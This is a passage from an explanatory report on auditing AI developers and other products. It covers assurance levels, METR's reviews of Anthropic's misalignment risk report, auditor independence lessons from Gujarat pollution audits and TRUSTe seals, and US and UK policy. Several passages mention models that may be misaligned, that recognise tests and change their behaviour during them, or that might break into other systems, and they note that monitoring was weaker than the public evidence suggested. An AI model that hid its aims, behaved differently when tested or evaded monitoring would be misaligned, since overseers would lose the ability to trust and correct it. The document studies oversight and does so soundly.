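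AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice in the industry as of January 2026, when the paper appeared. The auditor sees more than the public does but relies heavily on information from the company, and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. In the example, the auditor might try out the monitoring software and read the company's description of where it runs, but would take the company's word that the description is accurate and that staff use the same version. The auditor could conclude that the software catches most of the bad behaviour in the auditor's tests, but not that it covers all of the staff's work.

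At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company as a whole. In the example, the auditor could interview engineers and pick 300 of the staff's sessions at random from the company's logs. If monitoring had covered all 300, the 3/n rule from the discussion of testing would put the share of unmonitored sessions below 1%, with 95% confidence. If the company had picked the 300, the same result would be almost no evidence about the rest. The auditor still has to trust that the logs are complete, since a random sample from them cannot include unlogged sessions. The auditor could conclude that monitoring covers nearly all recorded use, and comment on how the company manages it.

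AAL-3 relies on still fewer assumptions and gives the auditor a view of all the relevant systems, procedures and risks. The auditor in the example might compare the session logs with an independent record of how much computing power the company used. Heavy computing use with no matching sessions would suggest that the logs are incomplete. If the two records matched, the auditor could conclude that the logs were probably complete, assuming nobody had falsified both.

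At AAL-4, the auditor drops that assumption as well and can rule out any deception large enough to affect the conclusions. For the monitoring claim, the auditor would need evidence the company could not have fabricated, even with time to prepare and staff willing to lie. The auditor could then tell the public that the claim is true without relying on the company's honesty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally, and call for research and early trials to change that. Anyone reading an audit of a frontier company today therefore has to assume some honesty on the company's part. This assumption matters more for a list of the company's projects, which could easily omit an embarrassing one, than for a model's score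 on the auditor's own questions, which would be hard to fake.

### METR's review of a claim about misalignment

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written on behalf of METR, examines one part of Anthropic's August report. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The worry is that such a model could do catastrophic harm if given important work, such as writing the code for its successors.

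Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that this risk was low for the models the company had by mid-July 2026. It based this conclusion on eight claims, most of which concern the models' abilities, their aims or the company's safeguards. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its models were good at acting covertly, and very unlikely that they had severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere. It thought its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from misalignment that it knew of or that appeared only in certain situations, but it considered them only "somewhat likely" to do so when misalignment was pervasive and unnoticed. It also acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

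The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had removed from the public one, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers made only minor changes, none of which affected their conclusions.

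The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its training of the models' aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

A reviewer's reasons for agreeing that a risk is low matter more to a reader than the agreement itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 0.05%. If the next model is capable enough to raise the 1% to 50%, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%, even though the company's safeguards and training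 are as good as before. Readers would know to watch the capabilities of later models only if they knew that the reviewer had agreed with "low" mainly because the first model was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

Doubt about the methods weakens the evidence in a different way. Suppose a company's methods would rate 90% of low-risk models as low-risk, but also 70% of higher-risk models. A reader who began 60% confident that a model's risk was low should be 66% confident after seeing that rating, by the odds formula used earlier for certificates. An outside reviewer who only reads the company's report has the same problem, because the reviewer has no results from better methods to compare with it.

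After reading the examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they were right, even a careful reader of all 186 public pages would have trusted the monitoring too much. Brundage and colleagues had warned of a similar situation seven months before the report came out.

The public cannot inspect those examples, so it has to rely on the reviewers' account of what they imply. There is some reason to accept that account, because the finding was unfavourable to Anthropic, which could have blocked it, and neither party had an obvious motive to exaggerate the weakness. A favourable remark based on secret examples would deserve less weight.

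### Deeper access and more redactions

METR had much better access for its next assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly six person-months. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff company computers, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic kept no veto over their risk analysis. As Brundage and colleagues describe the levels, this access is closer to AAL-2 than reading one internal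 report is.

METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

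Readers can check only part of this work because they cannot see everything the auditors saw. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers who saw it were unsure how to put it together. Other experts, who cannot see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

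METR handled this by negotiating the right to tell readers that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can then give less weight to conclusions that rest on hidden evidence. Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where METR noted it.

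### Conditions that cancel a finding

Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier AI companies change their models, software and procedures so often that a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding include the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. An expiry date alone is less precise, because a one-year finding would stay in force even if the company replaced its monitoring system in the second week, and would end after a year even if nothing had changed.

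METR's October verdict shows what such a condition might look like. Because the verdict rested mainly on the limited capabilities of Anthropic's models, it should lapse once the company starts using a substantially more capable one. The review appeared fourteen weeks after the Risk Report's cutoff date for Anthropic's models. How long such a finding stays valid depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a company's models would take twelve months to reach a dangerous level at the 2024–25 rate of progress. At twice that rate, they would take six months. At the ends of the range that METR considered plausible, they would take about nine months or about four. An auditor who set an expiry date would have to guess the rate of progress, but a condition on the model's measured capabilities would work at any rate.

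Most findings depend on several assumptions. If a finding needs five conditions to hold, and each has an independent 3% chance of failing in any month, the chance that all five still hold after six months is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. A reader who assumed the finding was still good would be wrong more often than right, even though each condition seemed quite secure.

The company will usually be the first to know when a condition of an audit finding fails, but it has a reason to keep the finding in force. The most useful conditions are therefore ones that outsiders can observe, such as the release of a new model or a serious public incident. For changes inside the company, Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly, a fresh review after major events, and periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture.

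Auditors also have to decide how large a change must be to cancel a finding, as certifiers do with software updates. If every small update cancelled the finding, people would learn to ignore the cancellations. An audit report has more room than a certificate to explain which changes matter and why. A lapsed finding removes a reason to trust the company but doesn't show that the company has become dangerous, so readers should go back to judging it on the remaining evidence.

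### What American rules ask for

In the United States, state laws, a voluntary agreement and federal proposals all dealt with outside audits of AI in 2026. They differ in whom they oblige to do anything:

| Measure | Status | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding law | Frontier developers |
| California AB 1405 | Binding law | AI auditors, and the state, which must keep a register of them |
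| California SB 813 | Binding law | A state agency, which must organise work on standards |
| Virginia HB 797 | Binding law | A legislative commission, which must study licensing |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | The companies that signed, by their own promise |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Proposed | Nobody yet |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Nobody yet |

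Illinois has the only law of the four that requires developers to be audited. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that took part in the drafting discussions, describes the law's main requirements. A frontier developer must have an independent audit every year, and the law sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. The developer must also publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, update it annually, and release a transparency report before it deploys a new or modified frontier model.

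Annual audits are slow for companies that change their models this often. A developer could comply fully with an annual requirement and still spend most of the year relying on a finding about a model it no longer uses. The transparency reports partly fill that gap, but they come from the developer.

California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", the term several American legislators use for outside assessors of AI. The state's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's law only directs a commission to study how the state could license independent verification organisations and to recommend legislation, which lawmakers might consider in early 2027.

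The draft federal *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte released for discussion in June, has a section on audits and assessments by independent verification organisations. It sits between a section on transparency and one that would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. This grouping is sensible because when auditors have to take a company's word for something, they can do so more safely if employees can contradict the company without losing their jobs. In July, Obernolte followed the draft with the text of a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation".

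Lawmakers can require audits faster than researchers can work out how to do them well. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, surveys plans for such audits in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) and describes effective assessment as an unsolved problem. Evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know are still very hard to design, and experts agree little about which risks matter most. Requiring audits by law would not change that, although it might create demand that funds better methods.

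The White House accord covers the largest AI companies but has no legal force. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that they break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these groups and make sure the company acts on them.

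The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open whether some of its measures should eventually become law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

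The layered design makes sense. In Anthropic's case, METR's doubts about monitoring concerned the first layer. A board committee that received them could demand improvements without publishing anything confidential. But customers would benefit only indirectly, since the auditor's report goes to the committee and customers may never see it.

The accord also does not specify how deep the external assessment should go. An assessor could satisfy it by reading one internal report or by spending eleven weeks inside the company, although these justify very different degrees of confidence. Attaching an assurance level to each report would show readers the difference. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with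 assessments of very unequal rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone relying on an audit under the accord will need answers to the same questions.

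## Independence and honesty of assessors

An assessor may know exactly how often an AI system misses tumours on scans and still give a hospital a misleading report. Expertise determines what the assessor can find, but whether the hospital learns of it depends on who pays the assessor, who sets the limits of the work, and what the assessor could lose by reporting bad news.

### How competent assessors mislead

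The best-known problem is that the vendor pays the assessor. An assessor that honestly fails a vendor paying £50,000 a year for a certificate may lose years of fees, because the vendor can take its business elsewhere. Fixing the fee in advance doesn't remove this pressure because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the assessor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. The bias need not be deliberate, since an assessor who gives a good client the benefit of every doubt may sincerely think each decision was fair.

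Some assessors helped design what they review. Desai gives the example of a firm that tests safety controls it helped a developer build. To report a fault, the firm would have to criticise its own work, and it may share the mistaken assumption that caused the fault.

An assessment with a narrow scope can mislead readers even if every sentence of its report is true. If a vendor asks for tests only on images from new machines, a hospital may mistake an accurate report on those images for an endorsement of the whole product. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* also cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

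For assessors of the most capable models, the need for access can threaten independence more than money does. Developers decide whether outsiders may examine an unreleased model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their findings to avoid losing access to the next one. Non-profits that take no fees face the same pressure, but they don't always give in. METR, for example, published its doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access for the next assessment.

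### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, the most polluting types of plant in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit. Auditors visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. They needed scientific qualifications and a new licence every two years, could audit a plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the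 readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
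- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

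Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the repeat checks found 59% of plants above it. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, while the checks found only 19% in that range. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a reading just under the limit was less likely to attract the regulator's attention than a much lower one.

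The results for all pollutants together were roughly as follows:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false passes. If auditors never reported a reading within the limit as over it, those under the old system passed 65% of the readings that were over the limit. So by the odds formula for certificates, a pass raised the chance that a reading was really within the limit from 56% to only 66%. On the same assumption, auditors under the new system passed 14% of the readings over the limit, and a pass raised the chance from 62% to 92%.

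Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central fund paid. Each firm had the same skills under both systems, so a lack of competence can't explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

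The share of pollution readings within the limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator mostly reserved harsh penalties for extreme pollution. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator acted on the results.

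The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors might simply keep a higher fee if no one checked their work, and checks without random assignment would still leave them a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

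Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015, using software to assign auditors at random. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* confirms that the official scheme also includes a predetermined fee and rechecking by experts. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

### Credit ratings before 2008

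Well-known assessors with reputations to protect can also give in to their clients. Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and before the 2008 financial crisis the borrowers usually paid for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans. The agency's internal monitoring team judged these investments more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that at least part of the agency had a more accurate view of the investments than its published ratings showed.

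Another study they cite compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both fit the pattern in Gujarat.

### Where AI audits differ from Gujarat's

In AI audits, the company under review usually chooses its assessor and either pays it or controls its access. The same kind of dependence undermined the audits in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues report that some developers don't name their assessors. Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could have switched on their pollution controls for the day, much as a model that recognises a test could change its behaviour during it.

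Audits of frontier AI lack other conditions that made the reform work. A second team in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and compare it with the same legal limit. But two assessors of a frontier model may choose different prompts, scoring rules and definitions of danger, so a disagreement doesn't show that either was dishonest.

Gujarat also had dozens of licensed audit firms that could do much the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Their organisations specialise, so a lottery might send experts on biological weapons to look for deceptive behaviour. Assessors also need time to learn how a developer works. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

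In Gujarat, a plant that refused an audit risked losing its water and electricity. But few laws yet require AI developers to accept an audit, so a developer that dislikes its assigned assessor can usually withdraw.

AI systems that read medical scans are better candidates for Gujarat's approach than frontier models are. Several laboratories could test a system on the same hidden set of labelled scans and compare its miss rate with a fixed standard. A regulator that already approves medical devices could assign the laboratory and collect the fee.

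### Website seals that attracted the wrong sites

Voluntary certification is also open to adverse selection, even if every assessor is honest. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compares websites certified by TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals, with other popular sites, about half a million in all. The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a firm on whose advisory board Edelman sat. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

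Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. An untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal.

Edelman checked whether certified sites did worse just because they were more complex and had more ways to fail. Among sites with downloads or email forms, the seal was still a bad sign. A better defence of TRUSTe is that SiteAdvisor tested for things the seal didn't cover. TRUSTe set no limit on how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow all of TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors seem to have read the seal as a sign of general good conduct.

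TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both statements are true, they don't refute the criticism, because a certifier that rejects 12% of applicants can still approve many bad sites if bad sites are especially likely to apply.

TRUSTe's enforcement was weak as well. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. According to the FTC (2015), the American consumer-protection regulator, TRUSTe also skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

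A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local business bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the study (1%) failed. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a random group of 287 sites would do as well about 7% of the time. Strictness also limited the scheme's reach. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

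TRUSTe's early members were better than its later ones. None of its 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The trend is approximate because Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their more recent behaviour. The trend fits his explanation that a bad seal survives because reputable early members give it a good name, which worse sites then profit from while the public is slow to notice.

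### How adverse selection cancels a certificate

Adverse selection is the tendency of worse suppliers to seek a certificate more often than better ones. The earlier example of 100 scan readers illustrates its effect. Sixty of them were sound, and the certifier passed 90% of sound products and 30% of unsound ones. When every vendor applied, a certified product had an 82% chance of being sound.

Now suppose only 20% of the sound vendors apply, perhaps because the others already have loyal customers, while 60% of the unsound ones do. The certifier receives 12 sound products and 24 unsound ones. On average, it passes 10.8 of the sound products and 7.2 of the unsound ones, so a certified product has a 60% chance of being sound, the same chance a hospital would have given it before anyone issued a certificate.

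The odds formula needs one more factor:

odds that a certified system is sound = odds beforehand × (application rate of sound ÷ application rate of unsound) × (pass rate of sound ÷ pass rate of unsound)

Here the ratio of application rates is one-third and the ratio of pass rates is 3, so they cancel exactly. The certifier has done useful work, because it raised the share of sound products from a third of applicants to 60% of certified products. But the hospital compares certified products with the whole market, where 60% are also sound, so the certificate is worthless for that purpose.

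The next table shows other combinations for the same market. The certifier always passes 90% of sound applicants.

| Sound vendors that apply | Unsound vendors that apply | Unsound applicants that pass | Chance that a certified product is sound | Chance that an uncertified product is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 60% | 80% | 36% | 70% |
| 60% | 20% | 30% | 93% | 42% |

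The middle row resembles TRUSTe, where the certified group was worse than the rest. In the last row, better vendors are more likely to apply, and the certificate is more informative than when everyone applied.

A strict certifier can discourage vendors of unsound products from applying. If a certificate is worth £100,000 in extra sales and applying costs £40,000, a vendor with a 90% chance of passing expects to gain by applying. A vendor with a 30% chance expects to lose money and doesn't apply, but would if the certifier passed 80% of unsound products. This assumes that vendors have a fair idea of how good their products are, which may not be true for a new AI product.

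Compulsory certification would end this kind of selection if everyone complied. In Gujarat, around 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no audit report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues think especially dirty plants were among them.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay AI auditors without making them depend on the developer. The money could come from insurers, business customers in high-risk sectors, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry. They see particular promise in insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, but recommend no single model because there is so little evidence. They call for progress by the end of 2026.

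Pooled payment would probably achieve little if developers still chose their auditors, because an auditor could still win work by being lenient. A pool also wouldn't remove auditors' fear of losing access. It could pay for METR's staff, for example, but it couldn't make a developer give them access. A law or a long-term contract would have to guarantee access before anyone knew the results.

Other professions also limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, usually to 10% or 15%. To keep every client below 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients of equal size. That is difficult in frontier AI, which has few developers, although a firm could add clients who make ordinary AI products.

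### Disclosing ties and waiting between jobs

Disclosing financial ties takes little effort and is already under way. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has a standard, AEF-1, that requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. A reader who knows about a tie can discount the report, but has no good way to know by how much.

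Gujarat's experience shows the limits of this remedy. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all knew who paid for the audits and agreed that the reports were unreliable, so the regulator treated most reports as a formality. This prevented misplaced trust but gave nobody better information about the plants.

Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving from a developer to an auditor, or the other way. This would reduce the influence of old loyalties and of hopes for a better-paid job. It would also leave auditors with less expertise, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have recently worked for the companies that build them and may still own shares. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company.

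### Legal protection and legal liability

Researchers not hired by any company have no client to please, but a developer's terms of service may forbid their tests, and the developer can close their accounts or sue them. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", a legal protection for people who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. This would allow more criticism from people the developer did not choose, but it would not give them access to anything inside the company.

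Auditors may also need protection from lawsuits. A developer whose share price fell after an honest report could sue a small audit firm, so such firms might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Edelman, by contrast, argues for more liability and suggests that certifiers who fail to take reasonable care should be liable for negligence. His example is TRUSTe, which earned a fee for each site it approved, lost almost nothing when it made a mistake, and told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications.

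These proposals conflict less than they seem to. A law could protect an auditor from a developer who dislikes an honest finding and still let customers sue over a careless approval. Commercial pressure pushes auditors towards leniency, so it makes sense for the law to push the other way. Brundage and colleagues would also make protection conditional on good practice, and they warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

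### Accreditation and a public overseer

Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. This would help buyers avoid unqualified assessors. But Gujarat's auditors reported false readings despite having the required degrees and licences, so an accreditor has to examine assessors' work as well as their qualifications.

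Brundage and colleagues want a public body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. It could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation, and it could attract experts by paying more than a government department. Brundage and colleagues recommend varied funding, many board members from outside AI and auditing, and a role for several governments in appointing the board, to keep the industry or a single government from controlling it.

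The American precedent is only partly encouraging. Duflo and colleagues point out that the 2002 reform put auditors under oversight but did not fundamentally change their incentives, and that the United States considered requiring companies to rotate auditors but did not adopt the rule. Companies still hire their own auditors. This oversight makes dishonesty riskier but does not remove the motive, so its effect depends on how often the overseer inspects and how severely it punishes.

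### The United Kingdom's roadmap

The British government has started with training and professional standards. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which it valued at £1.01 billion for 2024. Independent assessors were a fairly small part of the market.

The government considered three ways to ensure quality in its AI assurance roadmap, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). The law firm Wiggin (2025) explains that the government thought it too early to certify assurance companies because the market was too young for requirements that would suit all of them. The government chose to develop a profession first. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* notes that certification or accreditation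 of individual professionals could follow.

The government promised four immediate actions. By autumn 2026, it had put the organisations in place but finished little of the work:

| Promise | Progress |
|---|---|
| A consortium to build the profession | Launched in June 2026, with BCS, the professional body for computing, in the chair |
| A framework of skills and competencies | In preparation |
| A guide to what information assessors need from companies | In preparation |
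| An £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund | Announced in September 2025; a new measurement centre is a central part of it |

The consortium is also writing a voluntary code of ethics, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. In *One year on*, techUK, the technology industry's trade association, describes the code, the skills framework and the information guide as work in progress.

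MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) reported that the fund was due to open for applications in spring 2026. In January, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) reported that the government was investing £10.5 million in a centre at the National Physical Laboratory, and described the centre as a central pillar of the fund. In July, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still gave the fund's total as £11 million. If the centre's money comes out of that total, only £0.5 million remains for anyone else.

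Better skills and measurements would make assessors more competent, and agreed rules on access would make it harder for companies to withhold evidence. But none of the four actions changes who chooses or pays the assessor. Industry also has a strong voice in the work. techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group on behalf of companies that build, buy and use AI, according to its article *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). These companies' practical knowledge is useful, but some of them will be the assessors' clients.

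### Who audits the auditors

A public overseer raises the question of who will oversee it. Repeat checks are a partial answer, because the people who make them only have to measure the same thing as the auditor without depending on the same client. They don't have to be wiser than the auditor. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that made the checks belonged to a separate class of auditor and could not compete to audit the plants they visited.

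Even occasional checks can deter an auditor from cheating repeatedly. If each report has a 20% chance of being rechecked, and a recheck always exposes a false report, an auditor who falsifies one report will probably escape, but one who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance of escaping. In practice, a single mismatch proves little because pollution varies from week to week, so the Gujarat scheme judged auditors on their average error across many readings. There is tentative evidence that the prospect of a check is enough to improve accuracy. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after they had recently had a reading checked.

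For a scan reader, a second laboratory could rerun a random fifth of the assessor's tests. This would expose invented results and careless scoring, if the vendor had kept an exact copy of the version the assessor examined. The second laboratory's check would be weaker evidence about rare failures. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 cases, and an assessor reports 30,000 cases without a failure. A second laboratory might try 3,000 new ones. Even if the product fails at three times the limit, the second laboratory has a 41% chance of finding no failures.

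A repeat check also cannot reveal what the original test left out. If two laboratories use only scans from new machines, both will miss a fault that affects only older machines. Both will also miss any problem that appears only in a document the company showed to neither of them. When an audit depends on judgement, as METR's did at Anthropic, a second team could reach a different conclusion in good faith. Several such disagreements would at least give readers reason to put less weight on any one auditor's opinion.

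Planted faults would test an assessor more directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This would be hard to do with pollution, but software is easy to copy and modify, so an overseer could send an assessor copies of a scan reader with deliberate defects, such as a tendency to miss small tumours. An assessor who reported all of 20 such defects would probably miss fewer than 14% of similar ones, by the equation for tests without a failure. The test works only if the assessor cannot recognise the altered copies, and the result would be little evidence of whether the assessor would report kinds of fault that the overseer never thought to plant.

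The checkers can also become corrupt. Duflo and colleagues warn that Gujarat's checkers might eventually collude with the auditors, and their experiment was too short to rule this out. Rotating the checkers and paying them from a separate source would make collusion harder, because more people would have to agree to lie. Even if they all did, a hospital's own records of missed tumours could eventually contradict them.

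## What evidence costs and who can afford it

Second laboratories, repeat checks and planted faults make an assessor's report easier to believe, but somebody has to pay for them. The costs of producing evidence about an AI system can include computing, expert labour, secure access for the assessor and repeating the work after updates. The process can also cause delays, and documenting its own weaknesses may harm a company.

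A test of 30,000 cases without a failure supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. At $2 a case, the test costs $60,000. If the vendor updates its product every month and the assessor repeats the test each time, testing costs $720,000 a year. If an expert also has to review each result at $50 a case, the review alone costs $1.5 million for each version, or $18 million a year.

Both prices are plausible. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 task attempts, or $1.84 each, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from a coalition that promotes sharing test results. Fifty dollars buys 20 minutes of an expert's time at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled engineers in a study that The Decoder described, though a radiologist may well charge more.

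### Running the tests

The average of $1.84 hides a wide range. The coalition's article gives these costs for evaluations of AI agents:

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent on a set of general research tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One attempt at each of 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
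| PaperBench | One attempt to replicate each of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
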